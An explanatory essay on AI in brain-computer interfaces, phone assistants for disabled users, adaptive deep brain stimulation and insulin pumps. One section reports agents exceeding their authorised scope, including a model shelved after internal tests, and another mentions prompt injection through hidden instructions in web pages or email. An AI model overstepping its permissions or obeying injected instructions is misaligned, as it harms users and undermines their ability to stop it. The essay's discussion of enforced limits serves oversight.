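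These are large gains for a system that needs no surgery. But the tasks suited a copilot, because the researchers assigned the goals and there were only a few to choose from. At home, Ruth might decide halfway through that the fourth block should stay where it is. Hit rates and finishing times don't measure how easily she could stop the copilot from moving it. A man paralysed from the waist down can also presumably still push the equipment away, so he is a poor guide to how the system would suit someone who can't.

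In University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the researchers expects copilots based on more general models to infer intent much better. That seems likely, but a more general copilot would also have many more possible goals to confuse with one another.

Khajehnejad and colleagues stress that people change their neural strategies in response to what a decoder does. A copilot that quietly corrects every error changes the feedback its user gets, and over time she might start giving it rough hints instead of precise commands. She would do most everyday tasks faster but find it harder to do anything the copilot didn't expect. Nobody has followed copilot users long enough to know whether this happens.

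### Synchron's smart home

Rodney Gorham's house is closer to daily life than a table with four blocks. Gorham, an Australian with ALS who cannot speak or use his hands, has Synchron's Stentrode, an implant threaded through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. At an NVIDIA conference in March 2025, Synchron showed a video of him adjusting the lights, playing music, and switching on a fan, a robotic vacuum cleaner and an automatic pet feeder (pharmaphorum, *Synchron, Nvidia showcase AI for brain-computer interfaces*). He wore an Apple Vision Pro headset and had a small NVIDIA computer beside him (Buntz, 2025, *Watch Rodney, a paralyzed man control his home*).

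This depended on eye navigation together with BCI control of an accessibility feature on the headset, though Synchron (2025) also called it "direct thought-control". The combination keeps the user in charge better than direct thought-control would. If the eyes pick out an item and the implant confirms the choice, a stray brain signal can't activate the dog feeder unless Gorham is also looking at it.

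The video showed that one man could operate these appliances at home. It came with no error rate and no comparison to the same set-up without the NVIDIA software.

Chiral, the "brain foundation model" in the release's headline, was a plan. Synchron intended first to speed up decoding on NVIDIA's Holoscan platform, then to train the system in simulated homes to make it aware of its surroundings, and finally to train Chiral itself on users' de-identified recordings. At that point the company had 20 patient-years of experience with the implant. Five months later, Synchron described the implant in another release as "now powered by Chiral AI", a much stronger claim. As of June 2026, Synchron's news list had no item naming Chiral after the original announcement, and no published test shows what the model adds.

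The 2026 news is mostly about hardware. Gorham was still using his implant at home more than five years after receiving it, according to a March *Wired* article excerpted in Human Progress' *What It's Like to Have a Brain Implant for 5 Years*. In November, Synchron paused trials of its second-generation device, which is wireless and has fewer electrodes. The company found a performance problem in the lead connecting the implant to its electronics, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays *Wired*'s reporting. Synchron said it had identified no safety problem and had paused voluntarily.

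In 2024, several threads of Neuralink's implant slipped out of the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh. He lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the algorithm that read his signals. A company with a good copilot could respond to the same fault by raising a, which would give the copilot more control. The cursor would keep reaching its targets, but the user might not find out how much control she had lost.

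### When the AI should ask first

An assistant could avoid most mistakes by confirming everything with Ruth, but each answer costs her time and effort. A simple rule weighs the two. If the AI is correct with probability p, it should ask first when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Say p = 0.95 and being asked causes Ruth 2 units of trouble, on whatever scale she uses. Playing the wrong album might cause her 10. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so the assistant should go ahead. Sending a private message to the wrong person might cause her 100. The expected loss is then 5, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.95, the two options break even when a mistake would cause 40 units of trouble. For the private message, the assistant should skip the question only if it is at least 98% sure.

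The numbers have to reflect what matters to her. A company might overstate the burden of asking because frequent questions make its product look slow, and she, not the company, would have to apologise to her cousin for a mistake. The value of p also has to be calibrated, so that the assistant is right in about 95 of every 100 cases where it claims 95% confidence. And p has to cover the whole errand. A decoder's 95% confidence in the words "order my prescription" doesn't measure whether the assistant will pick the right pharmacy. Errors add up over a long task. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

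The rule also assumes that Ruth's answer arrives intact. If she answers through the implant, the decoder that may have misread the request must now read the reply. Let c be the chance that her "no" gets through when the assistant is wrong. Asking then prevents only a fraction c of the errors, and it is worthwhile when:

c × (1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

For the private message, c = 1 gives 5, as before. With c = 0.5, the benefit falls to 2.5, barely more than the cost of the question. Half the wrong messages still go out, now with a record that Ruth approved them. At c = 0.3 the benefit is 1.5 and the formula recommends not asking at all, although the expected loss from acting is still 5. (A "yes" misread as "no" wastes her time as well, which makes asking look slightly worse again.)

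c is likely to be low just when it matters, because fatigue or a shifted electrode can spoil both the request and the answer. If the decoder has turned "Dina" into "Tina" and the assistant asks Ruth to repeat her cousin's name, the decoder will probably produce "Tina" again. Showing her two photographs and letting her choose with her eyes would avoid both causes of error.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that language-model errors turn BCI users "into supervisors rather than beneficiaries", and that correcting a plausible mistake can take several rounds over a low-capacity channel. They answer that agents should report their confidence and ask when an input is ambiguous. Asking helps only if the user's reply is more reliable than her original request.

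The assistant can also wait, an option the formula leaves out. If leaving the message until Ruth's sister comes home means a loss of 3, waiting is better than accepting an expected loss of 5. The assistant should therefore not take an action with a large potential loss when it gets no answer, since the link may just be down.

Confirmation can also help prevent unintended commands from a brain interface. Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, ask whether a person would be fully responsible for a harmful command if a recording proved that it came from her brain. They raise the possibility that an "automatic" thought, over which she has little control, could trigger one. A second, deliberate step, preferably by another route, gives her a chance to stop such a command, for example one that would send a resignation letter she had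 only composed in her head.

### What phone and computer assistants add

Unlike the uses of AI described so far, an assistant on Ruth's phone or computer needs to know a lot about her, because ordinary errands involve several apps. To reschedule a hospital appointment, it may have to read the clinic's email, check her calendar, text her sister about transport and log in to the clinic's website. Some assistants work through connections that app makers provide. Others take screenshots and operate the device as a person would, so they can see whatever is open on the screen.

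Combining data from several apps can reveal things that no single app contains. A calendar with a weekly appointment, a pharmacy receipt and two messages to a friend may be enough to infer a diagnosis. Often the assistant won't need to infer it, because people have begun connecting assistants directly to their medical files. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT that let American users link their medical records. This could be very useful for Ruth, who finds it exhausting to explain her history to each new doctor. It would also give access to her records to software that writes to other people in her name.

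Manufacturers can also build their own interests into assistants. Erler and Müller mention advisers programmed to favour the manufacturer's own products or those of its partners. A confirmation request wouldn't reveal this. The assistant can honestly ask Ruth, "Shall I order from this pharmacy?", and she can answer correctly without learning that another one was cheaper.

Microphones and cameras are harder to limit to one person. An assistant that responds to a spoken name has to keep listening for it, so its microphone also picks up other people's speech. The UCLA copilot needed a camera to locate the blocks, and in a kitchen the same camera would capture anyone at the table. In 2024 Synchron announced a chat feature powered by OpenAI, and software that suggests replies generally works better if it can pick up the other person's question.

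Ruth's visitors haven't agreed to this, although she has. A nurse might reasonably object to having her remarks transcribed, and Ruth's sister, who lives there, can hardly avoid it. Even the implant may pick up traces of what they say, as Kunz and colleagues' seven-word test suggested. With a visible recording light, people at least know what is happening. Giving visitors a switch would be fairer, but one that turned off the microphone might also take away the help Ruth needs to join the conversation. A switch that stops storage but leaves live assistance running would be a better compromise.

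### The argument over system-wide access

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, criticized such broad access at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells your friends. It would need access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages, with something close to root permission, the highest level of access on a computer. It would probably send much of that data in readable form to a remote server for processing.

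Encryption doesn't solve this, because it protects a message only on its way between two devices. An agent on Ruth's phone reads the message after the phone has decrypted it. Even if Dina chose Signal with care and checked all her own settings, an assistant she has never heard of can still read her half of the conversation.

Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes frequent pictures of the screen so that users can search what they have seen. In May 2025 Signal began blocking such pictures of its Windows app by default. It acknowledged that the block could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility software, and let users turn it off. Whittaker's argument is strong on privacy, but a rule that shuts out agents may also shut out the tools that make a computer usable for disabled people. Screen readers, for example, have always needed access to everything on the screen.

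Companies have mostly answered criticism of this kind by changing their designs. After an outcry in 2024, Microsoft made Recall optional, encrypted its screenshots and kept them on the computer. When it added agents to Windows in late 2025, it left them off by default and gave them separate accounts with access to a limited set of folders. Apple emphasises processing on the device, or on servers designed not to retain the data, and lets app makers declare which actions its assistant may take. OpenAI has had its agent ask for approval before consequential steps such as purchases. The companies' underlying argument is that an assistant needs access to be useful, and that the user should decide whether to grant it.

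These measures address part of the objection. Local storage protects Ruth from a breach at the company, but not from an agent on her own phone that has permission to read the files. Asking before a purchase works well for someone who can tap a screen, but Ruth still has the problem of answering through her decoder. Letting the user decide does not help Dina. The companies also concede that instructions hidden in a web page or an email can trick agents, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

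### Agents that exceed their instructions

Some AI agents went beyond their authorised scope in 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests.

Those tests took place at a company with staff to watch the agent. They don't show how often a household assistant would do something similar, and one that orders medicine would have far fewer chances to. Even so, Ruth shouldn't treat an instruction as a limit. If she gives the assistant her bank login and tells it to spend no more than $60, it can still spend as much as the bank allows. A prepaid card with $60 on it would limit spending even if the assistant misunderstood her or followed an instruction hidden in an email.

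The same approach works for other permissions. An assistant can be allowed to draft messages to Ruth's employer but not send them, or to read emails from the pharmacy but no others, provided the phone enforces these limits. It should have no access to the settings that control its own permissions or to the app Ruth uses to speak. Otherwise, an assistant that has gone wrong could interfere with her attempt to stop it.

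Narrow permissions burden Ruth more than most people. When the assistant is blocked from an action, she may have to wait for her sister to do something that a person with working hands could do herself with a few taps. Ruth could reasonably let the assistant control the lights and music freely, since mistakes there do little harm and she can reverse them, and restrict what it does with money, medicine and messages. She can sort actions into these two groups by how much harm an error would do, which is the measure used in the confirmation rule.

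## How is an AI supervised when it stimulates the brain or doses a drug?

Ruth's assistant can hold a message until her sister comes home, but a device that controls a tremor or blood sugar can't wait, because the body keeps changing. These devices therefore run in a closed loop and adjust their own output. People do most of the supervising beforehand, when they decide how much the output may change and what the device does if something fails.

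### One loop, step by step

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through thin wires to a region deep in the brain. Martin, a hypothetical patient with Parkinson's disease, has one. His drug, levodopa, relieves his stiffness and slowness for a few hours and then wears off. Too much treatment gives him dyskinesia (involuntary writhing movements). A conventional stimulator delivers the same current all day, so the stimulation may be too weak before a dose and too strong after it.

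An adaptive stimulator varies the current. Medtronic's Percept does this with leads that record as well as stimulate. They pick up a rhythm of 8 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to strengthen as levodopa wears off and to weaken when the drug or the stimulation takes effect. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe the loop:

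1. The implant samples the voltage 250 times a second and calculates the strength of the rhythm in a narrow frequency band that the clinician has chosen for this patient.
2. It compares the result with two thresholds.
3. Above the upper threshold, it gradually raises the current. Below the lower one, it gradually reduces the current. Between the two, it leaves the current alone.
4. The current stops moving when it reaches a limit set by the clinician.

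With P for the strength of the rhythm, I for the current, T for the thresholds and s for a small step:

I_next = min(I + s_up, I_max) if P > T_high

I_next = max(I − s_down, I_min) if P < T_low

I_next = I otherwise

The clinician finds these numbers by testing. While Martin is off his medication, she looks for the highest current that controls his symptoms without troublesome side effects, which becomes I_max. Once the medication is working, she looks for the lowest current that still controls his symptoms, which becomes I_min. She then records the rhythm for 30 seconds at each limit, with Martin off his medication again. The reading at I_min becomes the upper threshold, and the reading at I_max becomes the lower one.

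Say Martin's limits are 2 and 3 milliamps. When his morning dose wears off, the rhythm passes the upper threshold and the current rises towards 3, which takes about two and a half minutes at the default setting. When the next dose takes effect, the current comes back down over about five minutes. Percept also has a faster, single-threshold mode that moves the current between its limits in a quarter of a second.

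The rhythm is an imperfect guide to how Martin feels. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), estimates that it accounts for about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients, though it may follow changes within one patient better. The rhythm is also a weak guide to tremor. Heartbeats and ordinary movements can contaminate the recording and trigger an unnecessary change in current. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, by Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), reports this problem in a study of eight people using the commercial system, six of whom still chose to stay on it.

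### Fixed rules and machine learning

Percept's rule is simple enough to write on a card and barely qualifies as AI. Most closed-loop devices now in use follow similarly simple rules.

| Device | What it measures | How it sets its output |
|---|---|---|
| Percept (Parkinson's disease) | A brain rhythm | One or two thresholds chosen by a clinician |
| NeuroPace RNS (epilepsy) | Brain activity where seizures start | A preset burst of current when a pattern chosen by a clinician appears |
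| Control-IQ (type 1 diabetes) | Glucose every five minutes | Equations that predict glucose and adjust insulin |
| iLet (type 1 diabetes) | Glucose every five minutes | Equations that adapt to the user's insulin needs over days |
| Elemind headband (sleep) | EEG | Sounds timed to a brain rhythm |

The iLet comes closest to a system that learns, but its designers fixed how it adapts. In brain stimulation, machine learning is still mainly a research subject. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, for example, used recordings from four patients to develop a model that predicts the beta rhythm. Koeglsperger and colleagues expect trained models to help combine several signals, since no single signal works for everybody.

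Using a trained model to set the current would make the devices harder to supervise. If Martin's current rises at three in the afternoon, anyone with his thresholds and the recording can work out why. A trained model might choose a better current, but with no explanation his doctor could check. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether a closed-loop device could be a moral agent, capable of violating its user's rights. Some of the arguments it reviews depend on behaviour so complex that the device's own engineers can't predict it. Martin's device follows a rule with two thresholds and two limits, which is far too simple to behave that way, and responsibility for his settings lies with the people who chose them and the company that built the rule.

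### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence for adaptive stimulation comes from ADAPT-PD, Medtronic's own trial. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) reports 85 participants at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France, 68 of them in the main group. All of them already had a Percept and were stable on constant stimulation. Participants spent about a month on their usual settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to tune the two adaptive modes. Participants next spent 30 days at home on each mode they found acceptable, in random order if they could use both. They knew that the stimulation was adaptive, but not which mode they had.

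Only 45 of the 68 people reached this comparison. Of the other 23, some had no usable signal, some felt worse and others left for practical reasons.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 91% of participants met the goal in the two-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode. The goal was undemanding, because participants met it if their daily hours of symptom control without troublesome dyskinesia fell by less than two compared with constant stimulation. Someone who went from 12 such hours to 10.1 counted as a success, although the FDA considers a gain of just one hour clinically significant.

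The two-hour margin was also set after the fact, so the FDA treated the results as descriptive and drew no formal statistical conclusion. The original margin depended on how much the participants' results varied, and the agency pointed out that this could produce a false positive. When the agency reran the analysis to include the people who had tried a mode and found it unacceptable, the success rates fell to 79% and 64%.

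The participants' diaries are more encouraging, at least for the slower, two-threshold mode. In that mode, good hours rose from an average of 12.3 to 13.6 a day, and hours of poorly controlled symptoms fell from 2.8 to 1.3. The single-threshold mode added 0.6 good hours, with an equally large standard error. The participants knew they had a new treatment, so some of the gain may come from hope. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it. They may have valued something the diary doesn't measure, such as steadier days. The next section considers whether a device that acts on the brain can affect its user's opinion of it.

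Side effects were most common during tuning. Doctors attributed them to the stimulation in 4 of 85 people before the adaptive modes were on, 39 of 70 during tuning, and 17 of 60 during the months of evaluation. Dyskinesia and a worsening of Parkinson's symptoms were the most common during tuning. The first figure isn't a fair baseline, because participants had long been settled on those settings and the trial counted any complaint that led to reprogramming. Still, the pattern suggests that people need the closest supervision in the weeks after an adaptive mode is switched on. One person had two serious events linked to the device, a fall and a spinal fracture, in an optional extension after the main follow-up.

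The FDA approved the feature on 20 February 2025. Japan had allowed it since 2020 and Europe since January 2025. The results paper came out seven months after the FDA approval, according to Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025).

Medtronic had already built the adaptive software into its Percept implants and left it disabled, so no new surgery was necessary. More than 40,000 people had a Percept, according to Medtronic (2025). If a patient's signal is good enough, a clinician can now use a tablet to switch the implant from constant to closed-loop stimulation. This considerably changes what the implant is allowed to do, so it should have a separate consent conversation.

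### Epilepsy and depression

Closed-loop stimulation has a longer record in epilepsy. The NeuroPace RNS, which the FDA approved in 2013, detects the electrical patterns that tend to precede a person's seizures and responds with a short burst of current. In its main trial, surgeons implanted the device in 191 people and left the stimulation off in half of them for three months, without telling them. Seizures fell by 38% in the treated group and by 17% in the untreated group. Dileep Nair and colleagues reported in 2020 that the median reduction had reached 75% after nine years, though by then the study had no untreated group for comparison, and people who do badly are more likely to drop out.

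ADAPT-PD had no blinded comparison with constant or no stimulation, so the RNS trial is better evidence that a brain implant of this kind works. But the RNS trial doesn't show that the benefit comes from the closed loop, which would require a comparison with the same amount of current delivered on a timer.

The evidence is much more limited for depression. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described one woman with severe, treatment-resistant depression. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms, and used it to trigger six-second bursts of current in another brain region, up to 300 times a day. Her depression lifted within weeks. But she knew she was receiving treatment, and we can't tell from one person's recovery how often the treatment would work. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider adaptive control of mood in Parkinson's disease still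 exploratory.

### Insulin pumps

Far more people, probably over a million, use a closed loop that doses a drug. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, so a pump delivers a slow background dose, and a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. Software such as Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose half an hour ahead and raises, lowers or stops the background dose. It can also add a larger correction dose, at most once an hour. The user still has to enter meals, because injected insulin acts more slowly than food raises glucose.

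In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of Control-IQ in 168 people. The share of the day that users spent in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while it stayed at 59% in a group with ordinary pumps and sensors. The difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day. One user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body lacks insulin, after a fault in the tubing that carries insulin under the skin.

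Dose caps matter more here than in brain stimulation, because insulin keeps acting for hours. Suppose a woman needs 1 unit an hour and her pump is capped at 3. If the sensor reads falsely high for four hours, the pump could deliver 8 extra units without exceeding its cap. If each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could lower it by 400, far more than she has to lose. Pumps therefore also track the insulin still active in the body, and some limit how long they run at the maximum. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system of this type on the American market, prompted the user to take a fingerstick test after four hours at the maximum.

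Alarms alert the user when the loop can't control glucose on its own. Dexcom's widely used sensors have an urgent alarm at 55 mg/dL that users can't permanently switch off. But frequent alarms disrupt sleep, and an alarm that drives people back to manual dosing makes them less safe. Many early users of the 670G gave up its automatic mode, partly because of its alarms and the fingerstick tests it required.

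How far a user can override the system also depends on its design. With Control-IQ, the user can give herself extra insulin, suspend delivery or turn the automation off. With the iLet, she enters her weight and the device calculates the doses. She can't set a background rate or order a correction. In a 2022 trial with 326 people, the iLet lowered average glucose compared with usual care. Some users are glad they don't have to calculate doses, but others have spent decades learning how their body reacts to a long walk, and the iLet gives them few ways to use that knowledge.

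### Why limits replace approvals

Control-IQ recalculates the dose 288 times a day, including about 96 times during eight hours of sleep. Nobody could approve each calculation. Percept's fast mode updates its measurement ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day, and it can move the current from one limit to the other in about the time a person takes to press a button after seeing a light. Even with more time, Martin would have no basis for approving or rejecting a change, because he can't feel the rhythm in his brain.

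The confirmation rule from the previous section therefore doesn't work here, but Martin and his clinician can approve a range of currents. If she has tried 2 and 3 milliamps in the clinic and he tolerated both, a false signal can at worst leave him at the wrong end of a range they have tested. This protection doesn't depend on the controller being right, and it would work just as well with a machine-learning model. It does depend on the tests, though, and a current that suited him in March may cause dyskinesia in October, after his disease has progressed or his medication has changed.

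Limits also don't ensure that the device is measuring the right signal. Some people have two separate stimulators, one for each side of the brain. The FDA's review notes that a Percept could pick up the current from the other stimulator and adjust its stimulation to that instead of to the patient. The current would stay within its limits, but the adjustments would be unrelated to the patient's symptoms. The labelling tells clinicians not to use the adaptive feature in people with more than one stimulator.

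Somebody therefore has to review the records. Percept stores ten-minute averages of the rhythm for up to 60 days, and the clinician can see what share of each day the rhythm spent above, between and below the thresholds. Martin can save a 30-second recording by pressing a button when he feels something is wrong. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe the clinician's work as moving from repeated manual adjustment to supervising the signal and the thresholds. This takes a different skill, and it happens weeks late, so between appointments Martin still has to notice for himself that he has started to shuffle.

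### When "off" is dangerous

Earlier versions of adaptive stimulation could reduce the current to zero. Stanslaski and colleagues report that this sometimes brought Parkinson's symptoms back in at least one study, so ADAPT-PD gave each participant a lower limit that still provided treatment. For some people, a complete stop is dangerous. Doctors have described a rare withdrawal syndrome, with severe rigidity and fever, in people with long-standing Parkinson's whose stimulation stopped because the battery ran out or an infection forced surgeons to remove the device, and some of them died.

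Percept's "pause" button accounts for this. When Martin presses it, the adaptive adjustments stop and the stimulator returns to a constant current programmed by his clinician, so he can reject the automation and keep the treatment. A separate control turns stimulation off. According to the FDA's review, the system shouldn't be implanted in a patient who can't operate the controller and has nobody to help.

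Insulin pumps need two safe states. If the software predicts low glucose, it should stop the insulin. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to the background rate that the user and her doctor set, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours if she gets no insulin.

A 2024 recall shows that an insulin pump can end up in the wrong state even when its dosing software makes no mistake. A version of Tandem's iPhone app, which many users thought of as a display, kept crashing and restarting, and the repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery. Pumps shut down earlier than users expected, sometimes overnight, and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, with 224 injuries and no deaths reported by mid-April.

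A device switches to its fallback only if it detects a fault. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low glucose readings over long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. Not all of these people used automated pumps. False lows are a particular problem for those who do, because the pump withholds insulin in response to a believable reading and nothing triggers a return to the preset rate. A fingerstick test would catch the error, which is a good reason to keep a meter on hand.

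### Sleep headbands

Some consumer devices now also use closed-loop stimulation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two headbands, the FRENZ Brainband and Elemind's, that read EEG during the night and respond with sound. Elemind's plays soft pulses of noise timed to the alpha rhythm, which is typical of relaxed wakefulness. The pulses are meant to disrupt that rhythm and bring on sleep.

In 2024 the company's researchers published a randomised trial, analysing data from 21 people who normally took more than half an hour to fall asleep. They fell asleep about ten minutes sooner on average in the week with sound than in the week without, but the results varied widely between people. Because the comparison week was silent, participants could easily tell the two weeks apart, and the trial can't separate the effect of precise timing from that of any gentle noise. Playing the same pulses at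 random moments would have been a better control. Research on sounds timed to deep sleep is similarly unsettled. A small experiment in 2013 found better memory the next morning, but later studies have often strengthened the brain waves without improving memory.

The manufacturer chooses the volume range and the rule, and nobody sets limits for the individual user. The customer accepts these settings by putting the headband on, and she is asleep for most of the stimulation. This is acceptable for a device that plays quiet sounds, because it can't do much harm within a sensible volume range and she can take it off without being any worse than before.

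The lack of a clinician matters more before the purchase. A doctor would ask someone who sleeps badly whether she snores, what she drinks and whether she is depressed, and might send her for a sleep apnoea test. A headband may improve her sleep a little and delay that visit by a year. She also has trouble judging whether it works, because her sleep score usually comes from the company that makes the headband. She could get a rough but independent check by writing down how she feels after nights with and without it.

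## Whose refusal counts when the device affects the mind that refuses?

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man whose brain stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. Three years after the operation he entered hospital in a chaotic state, with grandiose ideas and serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and his doctors judged him incompetent to make decisions.

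Changing the settings brought his mood back to normal, and he understood his situation again, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting gave him both movement and a clear mind. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the usable range had narrowed as his disease progressed. In the end he could live either in a nursing home, severely disabled and mentally well, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks.

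His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed there.

If his doctors had asked him during the mania and he had wanted to keep the stimulator on, they couldn't have told whether this was a preference or a symptom. They asked him with the stimulation off, so the current could not have produced his answer. But he was bedridden at the time, which gave him a strong reason to choose almost any alternative, and he was agreeing to enter a state in which his doctors would no longer accept his consent. Neither point makes his choice invalid, because seriously ill people often make competent decisions under this kind of pressure, and he had already experienced the mania.

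The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient may have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* criticises this as speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than on anything he said. Another possible explanation is that he simply wanted to walk.

### How often stimulation changes mood or personality

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that the circuits for movement there run alongside circuits for emotion and self-restraint, so the current can spread from one to the other. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery,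 attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation.

Doctors can usually resolve such problems quickly by changing the settings. Martin, the hypothetical patient from the previous section, can learn from cases like these what could happen to him, but not how likely it is. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality as the most common disorders. It also cites studies in which impulse control improved.

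Deep brain stimulation can improve behaviour because many patients then need less Parkinson's medication, which can cause gambling, overspending and hypersexuality. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of medication in EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial. The comparison group received medication alone, and all the patients knew which treatment they were receiving.

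*In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* examined different kinds of impulsivity in 20 patients, with the stimulator on and off, and with and without their drugs. Stimulation and drugs together made people worse at holding back a movement. Neither affected how much evidence people gathered before making a decision, or how strongly they preferred a small reward now to a larger one later. Those two tests are closer to what Martin does when he decides about his treatment, so the result is reassuring, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest effect.

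Personality is harder to measure. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, the relatives of 40 patients reported after three months that the patients planned less before acting. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 11 of 17 people with stimulators thought they had become less conscientious, but so did 10 of 15 people who had no electrodes in the brain and received levodopa from a pump. Both groups were comparing themselves with how they remembered being before treatment, often years earlier, and their disease had progressed since then.

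Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these effects. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies offered significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality or related traits, and they accused ethicists of building on speculation. Cyron (2016), by contrast, complained in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* that researchers explored psychiatric effects more hesitantly than cognitive ones. He also noted that large, experienced centres tend to report milder problems. Their figures may therefore be too optimistic for patients treated elsewhere.

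Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree with Gilbert that such changes are relatively rare, but doubt that better trials would show what causes them. Suppose Martin is impatient with his family only when the stimulator is on, which is also when he can move. The current may be making him impatient, or he may be impatient because he no longer needs help with everything. To tell which, researchers would need a control group whose symptoms had improved just as much without stimulation. Surgeons mostly operate after other treatments have failed, so few such people exist.

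Pugh and colleagues think the change matters whatever its cause. That seems right for deciding whether to respect Martin's refusal, which depends on whether he can understand and weigh his options. The cause still matters for what his doctor does next, because moving the stimulation to another contact on the electrode won't help if the problem is between Martin and his family. Some changes are the aim of treatment, not a side effect. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that people who receive stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder want their thoughts and behaviour to change.

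On this evidence, doctors should presume that a person with a stimulator means what he says. The exceptions are worrying because the person may not notice them. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who were delighted with how well they could move and had no complaints. Their families reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania. The behaviour stopped when doctors adjusted the stimulators.

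User satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence of benefit from a brain stimulator than from a pair of glasses. The ADAPT-PD participants who preferred adaptive stimulation despite having fewer good hours with it may have valued steadier days, but a slightly raised mood could have produced the same preference.

### Can a device violate its user's rights?

If stimulation does change someone's mind in a way she never agreed to, it matters who has wronged her. Tesink and colleagues ask whether the device itself could have done so. Their argument has four steps:

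1. A person holds rights over her mind against other moral agents, meaning beings that can act according to moral rules. Only a moral agent can infringe them.
2. A closed-loop device that uses adaptive machine learning may be a moral agent.
3. If it is one, and is separate from its user, it can infringe her rights by altering her mind in ways she hasn't consented to.
4. If it has become part of her own agency, it can't, because she doesn't hold these rights against herself.

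They defend the starting point with examples. Lightning can trigger a seizure, and a cat that urinates in a water tank can make someone delirious, but neither violates anyone's rights. This is hard to dispute, but the victim can still have a claim against someone else. Faulty brakes aren't moral agents either, yet an injured driver has a claim against the people who made them.

The idea that a device might be a moral agent comes from accounts that look only at how a system functions. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that anything autonomous, interactive and adaptive is an agent, and that it is a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences, even if it has no inner life. In 2016 Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues applied similar reasoning to brain devices. They argued that a device whose learning makes it too complex for its engineers to predict has intelligence and autonomy,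 and so seems to meet their criteria for moral agency.

Unpredictability is a poor test, though, because a roulette wheel is unpredictable and nobody blames it. The functional definition is also too broad. An insulin pump that adapts to its user's needs over several days runs by itself, responds to its surroundings and can seriously harm someone, but calling it a moral agent does not help us understand the harm.

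Stricter accounts of moral agency, such as Kenneth Himma's, require consciousness, on the grounds that a moral agent must be able to reason about right and wrong. There is no good reason to think a stimulator can do this. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that the matter is contested and assume the weaker definition for the sake of argument.

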